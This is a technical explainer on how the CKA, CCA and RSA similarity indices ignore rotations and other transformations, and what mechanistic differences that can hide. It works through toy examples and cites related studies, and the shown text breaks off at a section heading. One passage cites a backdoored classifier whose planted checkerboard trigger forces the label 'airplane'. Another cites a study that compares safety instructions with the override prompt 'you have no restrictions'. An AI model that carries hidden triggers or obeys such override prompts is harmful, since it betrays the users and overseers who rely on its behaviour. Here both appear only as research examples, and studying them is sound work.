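# Invariances of CKA, CCA and RSA and the mechanistic differences they hide

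## What similarity indices are for and what it means for one to ignore a transformation

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is. Each reduces the two networks' activity on the same inputs to a single number, a similarity index, where 1 means a perfect match. CCA is a classical statistical technique, and RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted to answer questions such as whether two networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn similar things, and which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of a differently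 built one. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list many later uses, including studies of how networks change during training and how extra width or depth affects them.

All three indices give the same score after certain changes to the activity, such as rotation. Some invariance of this kind is unavoidable, but it means that two networks can differ and still get a score of 1. Whether the difference matters depends on what the rest of each network does with the activity.

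### Activations and the components that read them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons), and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. It multiplies each of those by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

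To record what a layer does, a researcher runs $n$ inputs through the network and saves the activations of the layer's $p$ units. The result is an $n \times p$ activation matrix $X$, also called the layer's representation. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs.

Take four pictures: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Write the color as $c = 1$ for red and $c = -1$ for blue, and the shape as $s = 1$ for a square and $s = -1$ for a circle. Suppose that a layer has two units, and that the first has activation $3c$ and the second $s$. Then $X = (3c, s)$, or in full:

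| Input | $c$ | $s$ | Unit 1: $3c$ | Unit 2: $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Blue square | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Each unit's column sums to zero, so the columns are centered. They are also orthogonal, since their dot product is $3 - 3 - 3 + 3 = 0$, so neither unit's activation helps to predict the other's. Color separates pictures more than shape does in this layer. A red and a blue picture of the same shape are 6 apart, while a square and a circle of the same color are only 2 apart.

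Other parts of the network take these activations as input. The next layer's weight matrix forms weighted sums of them. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention head uses them to set how much information moves from one position in the text to another. A probe, which is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations to find out what they contain, takes the same input but is not part of the network. The general term for all of these is "downstream reader". In the example, a reader with weights $(1/3, 0)$ outputs the color and a reader with weights $(0, 1)$ outputs the shape.

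A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a subgraph of the network, a selection of units and connections, with at least one path from input to output.

### Why units have no fixed order

The obvious way to compare two networks would be column by column, unit 1 against unit 1 and so on. This fails even for networks that are the same in every respect that matters. A network with one hidden layer computes

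$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity and $a_j$ holds the unit's outgoing weights. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Anyone can swap two units, provided that each one keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, and every output stays as it was. In the color-and-shape example the swap turns $(3c, s)$ into $(s, 3c)$, and the reader of color changes from $(1/3, 0)$ to $(0, 1/3)$. A column-by-column comparison of the two versions would set color against shape in both columns and find nothing in common.

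The same holds for deeper networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) proves this by replacing each weight matrix $W_i$ with $P_i^\top W_i P_{i-1}$, where $P_i$ is a permutation matrix that reorders the units of layer $i$. The network's inputs and final outputs keep their order. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and the $P_i$ in one layer's weights cancels the $P_i^\top$ in the preceding layer's. The argument also applies to the channels of convolutional networks. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) traces the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

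The units in a ten-unit layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and there is no reason to expect two networks trained from random starting weights to have the same order. A similarity index for hidden layers must therefore at least ignore the order of the units. Some methods pair each unit with the unit in the other network that correlates with it most strongly, then average the correlations. These methods also ignore order, because reordering the units doesn't change which ones are paired.

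Ignoring order makes sense for hidden units, whose order has no meaning, but not for a classifier's outputs, where column 1 might stand for "cat" and column 2 for "dog". Klabunde and colleagues point out that two classifiers would count as equivalent under a permutation-invariant measure even if they put 100% probability on different classes. Similarly, they note that rotating word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) would destroy the meaning of an axis designed to run from "bright" to "dark".

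### The definition of invariance

Kornblith and colleagues state the property as an equation. An index $s$ is invariant to invertible linear transformation if

$$s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB)$$

for all matrices $A$ and $B$ of full rank. Multiplying by $A$ replaces each unit by a weighted mixture of the old units, and full rank guarantees that another matrix can undo the mixing. Narrower invariances come from allowing only some matrices. If $A$ and $B$ may only be rotations or reflections, the equation defines invariance to orthogonal transformation. The two matrices need not match each other, so either network may change on its own.

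If $Y = XA$ for some allowed $A$, then $s(X, Y) = s(X, XA) = s(X, X) = 1$. Because this equation holds exactly for any number of inputs, the index cannot be used to distinguish $X$ from an allowed transformation of $X$, even with more data.

Klabunde and colleagues distinguish six classes of transformation in the literature. The table shows how each affects the geometry of the inputs, meaning the distances between rows of $X$ and the angles between those rows, measured from the origin.

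| Class | New activations | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $XP$, columns in a new order | Same | Same |
| Orthogonal | $XQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$ | Same | Same |
| Isotropic scaling | $aX$ with $a > 0$ | All multiplied by $a$ | Same |
| Translation | The same vector added to every row | Same | Generally change |
| Invertible linear | $XA$ with $A$ invertible | Generally change | Generally change |
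| Affine | $XA$ plus a translation | Generally change | Generally change |

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear one. CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling and translations. RSA has much the same invariances, depending on how the researcher measures the similarity of two inputs, and CCA is invariant to all invertible affine transformations. All three are invariant to much more than permutation, but the arbitrary order of units justifies only permutation invariance. The other invariances need a separate justification, usually that later layers could cancel the change.

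According to Klabunde and colleagues, a similarity index should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the two representations count as equivalent. An index that ignores too much can give a high score to networks that compute differently, and one that ignores too little can give a low score to networks that compute the same function. Indices also disagree with one another because they ignore different transformations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes how different measures often support conflicting conclusions about which systems are alike.

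### Same activations, same function, same mechanism

Calling two networks "the same" can mean that their activations match at some layer on some set of inputs, that they compute the same function and so give the same output for every input, or that they share a mechanism, the intermediate steps that lead from input to output. A similarity index measures only how well the activations match, so it can't show that the networks share a function or a mechanism without further argument.

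Two networks can have identical activations at a layer and still compute different functions. Suppose both have the layer $X = (3c, s)$, but one ends in the reader $(1/3, 0)$, which outputs color, and the other ends in $(0, 1)$, which outputs shape. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does here.

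Conversely, networks that compute the same function can have very different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2 W_1 x$ with no nonlinearity. They could reshape the hidden activations almost freely, because a matching change in $W_2$ cancels a change in $W_1$. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found the same freedom in ReLU networks. They started with tiny networks that had learned XOR (answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) and widened them in ways that preserve the function, such as adding a unit whose outgoing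 weights are zero. Two networks with exactly the same function could then have almost uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs, while networks with different functions could have highly correlated ones. Because the researchers constructed these networks deliberately, the results prove that such cases are possible but don't show how often ordinary training produces them.

Trained networks can reach the same answers in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which hidden units carried the answer, they ran a network on one sequence, replaced the activations of some units with those from a different "donor" sequence, and let the network continue. If the output then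 followed the donor's count, those units were enough to carry the answer. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Similarly, among five copies of the language model GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed, the answer to a sentence-completion task needed two attention heads in some and three in others, at a threshold of 95%.

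Counts like these are somewhat fragile, since a tiny change near the threshold can move the number by one, and two networks can be equally accurate on a task without computing the same function. But He and colleagues also built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs at a fixed delay have exactly the same probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can separate them. Recording a single internal unit separates them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

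Questions about mechanism also arise within one network. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker planted during training. The classifier may give the same output, "airplane", either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because someone has pasted a small checkerboard onto it. Activations are evidence about which reason applies, but they are not conclusive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the features that are active on an input, which current methods can find, from the active mechanisms, which are in the network's parameters.

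A network does not always have a single mechanism to compare. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found many different circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and two different algorithms that passed a strict test by intervention. Whether two networks have the "same mechanism" therefore depends on the level of description and the test, and anyone who claims it should name both.

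The difference matters most when someone argues that two models, or two sets of inputs, go through the same processing and that test results for one therefore hold for the other. A safety evaluation is already an inference from test performance to conditions outside the test, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts it, and it requires some reason to think that a pass reflects a lasting property of the system. A shared mechanism would be a stronger reason than a shared score. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used CKA to measure how far various standing instructions shifted each layer of a language model from its state without instructions. The layer-by-layer profiles for restrictive safety instructions and for "you have no restrictions" had an average correlation of 0.997 across 14 models, and the paper concluded that both engage the same computational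 pathways. But such a profile records how much each layer moved, so two instructions that push the activations in opposite directions can share it. The paper's own probes also distinguished five categories of instruction at every layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average, including layers where CKA stayed near 1. The analysis in *ParaBridge* (2026) is better supported because it adds an intervention to the CKA comparison. It compares a speech model before and after fine-tuning, and CKA stayed above 0.998 until the last two of 48 layers. The researchers then copied activations from the tuned model into the original on 30 queries. Copying at the middle layers they tested barely changed the next-word predictions, while copying just below the output changed them clearly.

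## How CKA and RSA are computed and why they ignore rotation

CKA and RSA compare two layers without pairing their units. They measure how similar the inputs are to one another within each layer, then how closely the two sets of similarities match. Comparing activity directly would require a mapping from neurons to model units, which *Representational geometry* describes as difficult to establish and generally requiring a separate data set. A table of similarities has one row and one column per input, however wide the layer is, so a researcher can compare the tables from any two layers entry by entry. The table depends on the lengths of the activity vectors and the angles between them, but not on the choice of axes, so rotation usually doesn't change the score.

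### Linear CKA step by step

The first step is to center the activation matrices by subtracting from each column its mean over the inputs. Below, $X$ and $Y$ are centered matrices with $n$ rows each and possibly different numbers of columns.

The second step is to form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. For the color-and-shape layer $X = (3c, s)$, with the pictures in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, it is

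$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & -8 & -10 \\ 8 & 10 & -10 & -8 \\ -8 & -10 & 10 & 8 \\ -10 & -8 & 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product is 8 for the two red pictures and $-10$ for the red square and the blue circle, which differ in both color and shape.

The third step is to multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each matrix. The size here is the Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries:

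$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\, \|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The middle expression is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, treated as lists of $n^2$ numbers. The right-hand one follows from an identity that Kornblith and colleagues use, $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$. The matrix $Y^\top X$ holds the dot product of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. Multiplying corresponding Gram entries and summing over all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same result as summing these squared dot products over all pairs of units, so units don't have to be matched one to one. The score lies between 0 and 1 because it is a cosine whose numerator is a sum of squares.

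Many papers write the same formula in terms of HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Multiplying by $H$ centers $K$ and $L$. CKA is $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$ divided by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}$, so HSIC's factor of $1/(n-1)^2$ cancels. Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s.

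Color dominates in the layer $X = (3c, s)$, while shape dominates in the layer $Y = (c, 3s)$. Their Gram matrices are $K = 9cc^\top + ss^\top$ and $L = cc^\top + 9ss^\top$. The matrices $cc^\top$ and $ss^\top$ are orthogonal and have the same norm, so the CKA score is $(9 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 9)/(81 + 1) \approx 0.22$. Both layers encode only color and shape, and a linear probe could recover either feature from either layer. The score is low because CKA depends on how far apart each layer places the pictures.

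### Why rotation and scaling have no effect

For any orthogonal matrix $Q$ and any positive number $a$,

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$
$$(aX)(aX)^\top = a^2\, XX^\top.$$

Rotating or reflecting a representation leaves its Gram matrix unchanged. Scaling the representation by $a$ multiplies the Gram matrix by $a^2$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. Centering removes any constant added to a column, because it subtracts the column's mean.

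Rotating the example layer by 45 degrees gives $\left(\frac{3c - s}{\sqrt 2}, \frac{3c + s}{\sqrt 2}\right)$, so each unit now mixes color and shape. The Gram matrix printed above does not change, so CKA between the two versions is 1. However, a readout that kept its old weights would now give a different output.

Dividing by the norms makes a large difference. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and counted a success if it was at the same depth. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for HSIC without the normalization. The test shows only that CKA can find a layer's position in the network.

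### A score of exactly 1 and a score of 0.95

The cosine of the angle between two matrices is 1 only when one is a positive multiple of the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this condition as the two centered geometries lying on the same ray. If $XX^\top$ is a positive multiple of $YY^\top$, we can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros to make the widths equal, then turn $X$ into $Y$ with a rotation or reflection and a single scale factor. Two layers with a score of exactly 1 can therefore differ on the tested inputs only by a rotation or reflection, a single scale factor and a constant shift. A linear readout can extract the same information from either layer if its weights are suitably adjusted.

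The layers can have different widths. *Geometric Stability* (2026) rotates a layer onto its principal axes, the directions in which its activations vary most, and deletes the coordinates that never vary. CKA between the original layer and the shortened version is exactly 1.

No such guarantee holds for a score slightly below 1. Compare $X = (3c, s)$ with a layer $Y = (3c)$ that has only the color unit. CKA is $9/\sqrt{82} \approx 0.994$, even though no reader of any kind could recover shape from $Y$. More generally, CKA between $(ac, s)$ and $(c)$ is $a^2/\sqrt{a^4 + 1}$. At $a = 1.75$, CKA is 0.95, although the missing shape unit accounts for about a quarter of the first layer's variance.

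The score stays high because the norms square the entries of the Gram matrix, which are already products of activations, so each direction is weighted by the square of its variance. In $(3c, s)$, shape has a tenth of the variance but contributes only 1/82 of the squared norm. CKA can be written as a version of CCA that weights directions by their variance. A score of 0.95 shows that the high-variance directions largely match, but the low-variance ones can differ almost freely.

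The weighting can also lower the score for networks that compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* notes that duplicating units changes how much each direction contributes to the Gram matrix. If we replace the shape unit in a layer $(c, s)$ with nine identical copies and give each copy a ninth of the original outgoing weight, the next layer receives the same input, but CKA between the two versions is only 0.78.

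### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

CKA works with other measures of similarity between inputs, called kernels, in place of the dot product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The kernel depends only on distances, so rotations, reflections and constant shifts leave it unchanged.

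Unlike rotation, scaling changes every distance. In the layer $(3c, s)$ the median distance between pictures is 6. With $\sigma = 2.4$, the red square and the red circle, which are 2 apart, have a similarity of 0.71. If all activations grow tenfold and $\sigma$ stays at 2.4, that similarity drops to almost zero, and each picture is similar only to itself. RBF CKA with a fixed bandwidth is therefore not invariant to isotropic scaling. Kornblith and colleagues restored the invariance by setting $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance, so that it scales with the activations. In their layer-matching test, the accuracy of RBF CKA depended on this fraction, reaching 80.6% at 0.2, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. Since the RBF kernel rarely did better than the dot product, they used linear CKA for most of their results.

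### RSA as a family of indices

RSA starts from a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), an $n \times n$ table of how different a network's activations are for each pair of $n$ inputs. The researcher computes one RDM per network and compares the two. What RSA ignores depends on the dissimilarity measure used to build the RDMs and the method used to compare them.

**The dissimilarity.** *Representational models* writes two common options in terms of the Gram matrix, here $G$:

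$$d^2_{\text{Euclidean}}(i, j) = G_{ii} - 2G_{ij} + G_{jj}, \qquad d_{\text{cosine}}(i, j) = 1 - \frac{G_{ij}}{\sqrt{G_{ii}\, G_{jj}}}.$$

(The paper also divides the first by the number of measurement channels, which makes no difference here.) A rotation doesn't change $G$, so it changes neither of these.

Adding the same vector to every activation vector leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but generally alters cosine distances, because it changes the angles measured from the origin. Cosine distance ignores the length of each input's activation vector, which CKA takes into account. If the layer responded twice as strongly to the red square alone, every cosine distance would stay the same.

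The third common option is correlation distance, 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activation vectors. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that this equals cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean. That mean is taken over the units for one input, whereas CKA's centering subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs. Subtracting it removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, the direction in which all units increase equally. A rotation generally puts a different part of the activity along that direction, so the subtraction removes something different.

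In the two-unit example, a 45-degree rotation switches the RDM from sorting the pictures purely by color to sorting them purely by shape. Before the rotation, the activations are $(3c, s)$. Subtracting the mean over units turns the red square's $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$ and the red circle's $(3, -1)$ into $(2, -2)$. These point the same way, so their correlation distance is 0. Both blue pictures point the opposite way, at a distance of 2 from the red ones. After the rotation, the red square's activations are proportional to $(2, 4)$ and the red circle's to $(4, 2)$, which become $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ when the mean is subtracted. The two squares are now at distance 0 from each other, as are the two circles. The Pearson correlation between the two RDMs is $-0.5$, while CKA between the same two layers is 1. In a wide layer, subtracting the mean removes only one direction among many, so a rotation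 usually changes the RDM less, unless that direction carries much of the variance.

Sources disagree about RSA partly because they discuss different variants. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe RSA based on correlation or cosine as sensitive to rotation, which is true of correlation distance but not of cosine distance. Klabunde and colleagues list the original form of RSA, which uses correlation distance, as invariant to translation, while *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* says that shifts in the origin affect it. Each claim holds for some shifts. Adding the same number to every unit leaves the distances unchanged, because correlation subtracts the mean over units, but adding different numbers to different units generally changes them.

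Neuroscientists also use Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales activation space so that measurement noise is equally strong in every direction. If they estimate the noise from the same units, an invertible linear map changes the noise and the signal together and leaves the distances unchanged. This form of RSA is therefore invariant to invertible linear maps, as CCA is.

The table applies to RDMs computed without first centering the columns. Centering them would make every row invariant to all constant shifts.

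| Dissimilarity | Rotations and reflections | Isotropic scaling | Constant shifts | Also ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | All | Yes, through the comparison step | All | – |
| Cosine | All | Yes | None in general | Length of each input's vector |
| Correlation | Only those that keep the all-units direction, such as permutations | Yes | Only the same shift for every unit | Each input's mean over units, and the length of what remains |
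| Mahalanobis, noise estimated from the same units | All | Yes | All | Every invertible linear map |

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) orders the ways of comparing two RDMs from strictest to most lenient. The strictest is the Euclidean distance between the RDMs, which requires the dissimilarities to match in absolute size. Cosine similarity allows one RDM to be a multiple of the other, which makes RSA with Euclidean distances invariant to isotropic scaling. Pearson correlation also allows a constant difference between them. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the dissimilarities, so the two RDMs need only put the pairs of inputs in the same order. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the paper that introduced RSA in 2008 computed the RDMs with correlation distance and compared them with Spearman correlation.

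*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that Spearman RSA gives the same score for Euclidean distances and their squares, because Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances. The choice can change the score with Pearson correlation. Using only the order also hides some stretching. In a layer $(ac, s)$, the distance between two pictures is 2 if they differ only in shape, $2a$ if they differ only in color, and $2\sqrt{a^2 + 1}$ if they differ in both. The order is the same for every $a$ above 1, so Spearman RSA gives $(3c, s)$ and $(1.01c, s)$ a score of 1. Replacing 1.01 with 0.99 swaps the order of the first two distances and lowers the score to 0.5, while CKA only falls from 0.79 to 0.77. Spearman RSA isn't strictly invariant to stretching, since whether the score changes depends on the data. With thousands of pairs of inputs, small changes also reorder only some of the pairs,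 so the score changes more smoothly.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman can matter little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) ran the same analysis of brain scans with both, and the alignment strengths of the brain regions correlated at 0.99. When CKA replaced Pearson RSA, the correlation was 0.91. CKA gave higher alignment to one region of the visual cortex and lower alignment to the early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

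### When RSA and CKA are the same index

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA is identical to linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, centers both RDMs, and then compares them with cosine similarity. Centering an RDM means subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adding back the mean of the whole table. In matrix form, this replaces $D$ with $HDH$, where $H$ is the same matrix as in HSIC.

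The proof is short. The squared distances are $D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. The term $K_{ii}$ is constant along each row and $K_{jj}$ is constant down each column, so centering removes both. What remains is

$$HDH = -2\,HKH.$$

The centered RDM is $-2$ times the centered Gram matrix. This holds for both networks, so the factors of $-2$ cancel in the cosine. Williams notes that mathematicians had published essentially the same result for other purposes, but neuroscientists and deep learning researchers had largely overlooked it.

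Dropping the centering changes the scores considerably. A layer that contains only color, $X = (c)$, and one that contains only shape, $Y = (s)$, have a CKA of 0. For the six pairs of pictures, the squared distances are $(0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0)$ in the first layer and $(4, 0, 4, 4, 0, 4)$ in the second. The cosine of these two lists is 0.5, while their Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after centering each list, is $-0.5$.

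The cosine is positive because distances are never negative, so any pair of inputs that both networks separate adds to the score. Williams gives an example with three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 but uncentered RSA is about 1/3, and reports that no arrangement of three points in the plane gives a lower uncentered RSA score. He leaves open whether centering is always desirable. Pearson correlation doesn't satisfy the conditions either, because it subtracts one overall mean instead of the row and column means. The result doesn't cover Spearman comparison.

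The equivalence also holds for RBF CKA, where the matching dissimilarity is $2 - 2k(x_i, x_j)$ and $k$ is the RBF kernel. This dissimilarity grows with distance but levels off at 2, so RBF CKA is a form of RSA that distinguishes near pairs from far ones and treats all very distant pairs alike.

### High scores when units outnumber inputs

The CKA formula above is biased upward when the number of inputs $n$ is small compared with the number of units, so two layers of random noise can score close to 1.

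The diagonal of the Gram matrix causes this. Suppose the activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of an input's activations with themselves is then about $p$, while the dot product for two different inputs is typically about $\sqrt{p}$ in size, positive or negative. The $n$ diagonal entries add about $np^2$ to the squared norm of the Gram matrix, and the roughly $n^2$ other entries add about $n^2 p$. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the diagonal dominates and both Gram matrices are close to multiples of the identity matrix. The angle between them is therefore small, even though the two layers have nothing in common except that each input is similar to itself.

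Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for random matrices with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1 + n + 1}}\, \sqrt{\frac{p_2}{p_2 + n + 1}}.$$

The approximation gives 0.91 with 10,000 units in each layer and 1,000 inputs, but 0.01 with 100 units in each layer and 10,000 inputs. They tested the effect by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over that range, the approximation rises from 0.07 to 0.71, even though the matrices are unrelated.

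The debiased version of CKA removes this effect. It sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and then centers the remaining entries $a_{ij}$ with slightly different denominators:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell} a_{i\ell} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,\ell} a_{k\ell} \qquad (i \neq j),$$

with $\tilde a_{ii} = 0$. The score is again the cosine between the two resulting matrices. Debiased CKA ranges from $-1$ to 1, and for unrelated data it scatters around 0. It is still a function of the Gram matrices alone, so it remains invariant to rotation, isotropic scaling and constant shifts. Debiasing corrects for the shortage of inputs and leaves untouched the differences that CKA ignores by design.

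The bias can change a study's conclusions. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Their functional MRI data covered 720 images, with an average of 997 measurement points in the primary visual cortex. Standard CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, and it fell only slightly when they shuffled the data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched functional MRI data. It also showed that early visual areas correspond to early network layers and later areas to later layers, an earlier finding that standard CKA had obscured. For magnetoencephalography, their other type of recording, debiased CKA was zero even with correct matching, so nothing in the standard score for those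 recordings reflected the pictures.

Shuffling, or randomly re-pairing the inputs, is a useful check on any index. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turns it into a correction by using the shuffled scores as the baseline. For CKA, the corrected scores closely match those from the debiased formula, and the method also works for indices that have no such formula. With many inputs, little is left to correct. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and debiased CKA on shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054.

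Recording only some of a layer's units has the opposite effect: CKA and CCA then underestimate the similarity of the full populations, as Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. With few units, the main directions of variation in the sample differ from those of the whole layer. When they replaced an image classifier's activations with a small number of random projections and computed CKA between the reduced and full versions of the same layer, the score fell as the number of projections shrank. This matters most for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons, but it also applies to anyone who subsamples the units of a large network to save computation. Such a comparison can contain both errors, and debiasing for the number of inputs corrects only the one that raises the score.

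## How CCA is computed and why it ignores every invertible linear map

CCA compares the weighted sums that can be computed from two layers' activations, whereas CKA and RSA compare tables of similarities between inputs. CCA finds one weighted sum for each layer so that the two correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs. An invertible linear map of the activations doesn't change which outputs weighted sums can produce, so it doesn't change the score.

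### Canonical correlations

Let $X$ and $Y$ be centered activation matrices with $p_1$ and $p_2$ units, where $p_1 \leq p_2$. The first canonical correlation is

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\, Yv),$$

where $w$ and $v$ are the weights of the two readers. For the next pair, CCA maximizes the correlation again, but now the new outputs must be uncorrelated with the earlier outputs from the same layer. Without this condition the search would keep finding the same pair. It stops after $p_1$ pairs, and each $\rho_i$ lies between 0 and 1.

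In the color-and-shape example, the layers are $X = (3c, s)$ and $Y = (c, 3s)$. Weights of $(1/3, 0)$ on $X$ and $(1, 0)$ on $Y$ both output the color $c$, so $\rho_1 = 1$. Weights of $(0, 1)$ on $X$ and $(0, 1/3)$ on $Y$ both output the shape $s$, so $\rho_2 = 1$ too.

If the second layer is instead $Y = (c, s + cs)$, its second coordinate includes the product $cs$, which is 1 for the red square and the blue circle and $-1$ for the other two pictures. This product is uncorrelated with both color and shape. Color still gives a correlation of 1. The best remaining pair is $s$ and $s + cs$, which correlate at $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, because no linear combination of $3c$ and $s$ can produce $cs$.

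Two common ways to combine the correlations into one score are to average them or to average their squares. In this example, the mean canonical correlation $\bar\rho$ is 0.85, and the mean squared canonical correlation $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is 0.75. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced CCA for comparing deep networks and used the mean correlation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also defines its similarity measure as the mean correlation.

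### CCA as the overlap of two subspaces

Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the subspace spanned by the columns of its activation matrix $X$, which is the set of all outputs $Xw$ that a linear readout can produce.

To compare two such subspaces, we first give each an orthonormal basis, made of vectors that have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. One choice is

$$Q_X = X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}, \qquad Q_Y = Y(Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}.$$

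This step is also called whitening. It assumes that no unit is an exact linear combination of the others. Every reader output $Xw$ of length 1 equals $Q_X a$ for some vector $a$ of length 1, and the same holds for $Yv = Q_Y b$. The correlation between them is $a^\top Q_X^\top Q_Y\, b$. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, and the remaining singular values are the remaining canonical correlations. Geometrically, they are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Kornblith and colleagues write the two summaries as

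$$\bar\rho = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_*}{p_1}, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values.

### Why invertible linear maps drop out

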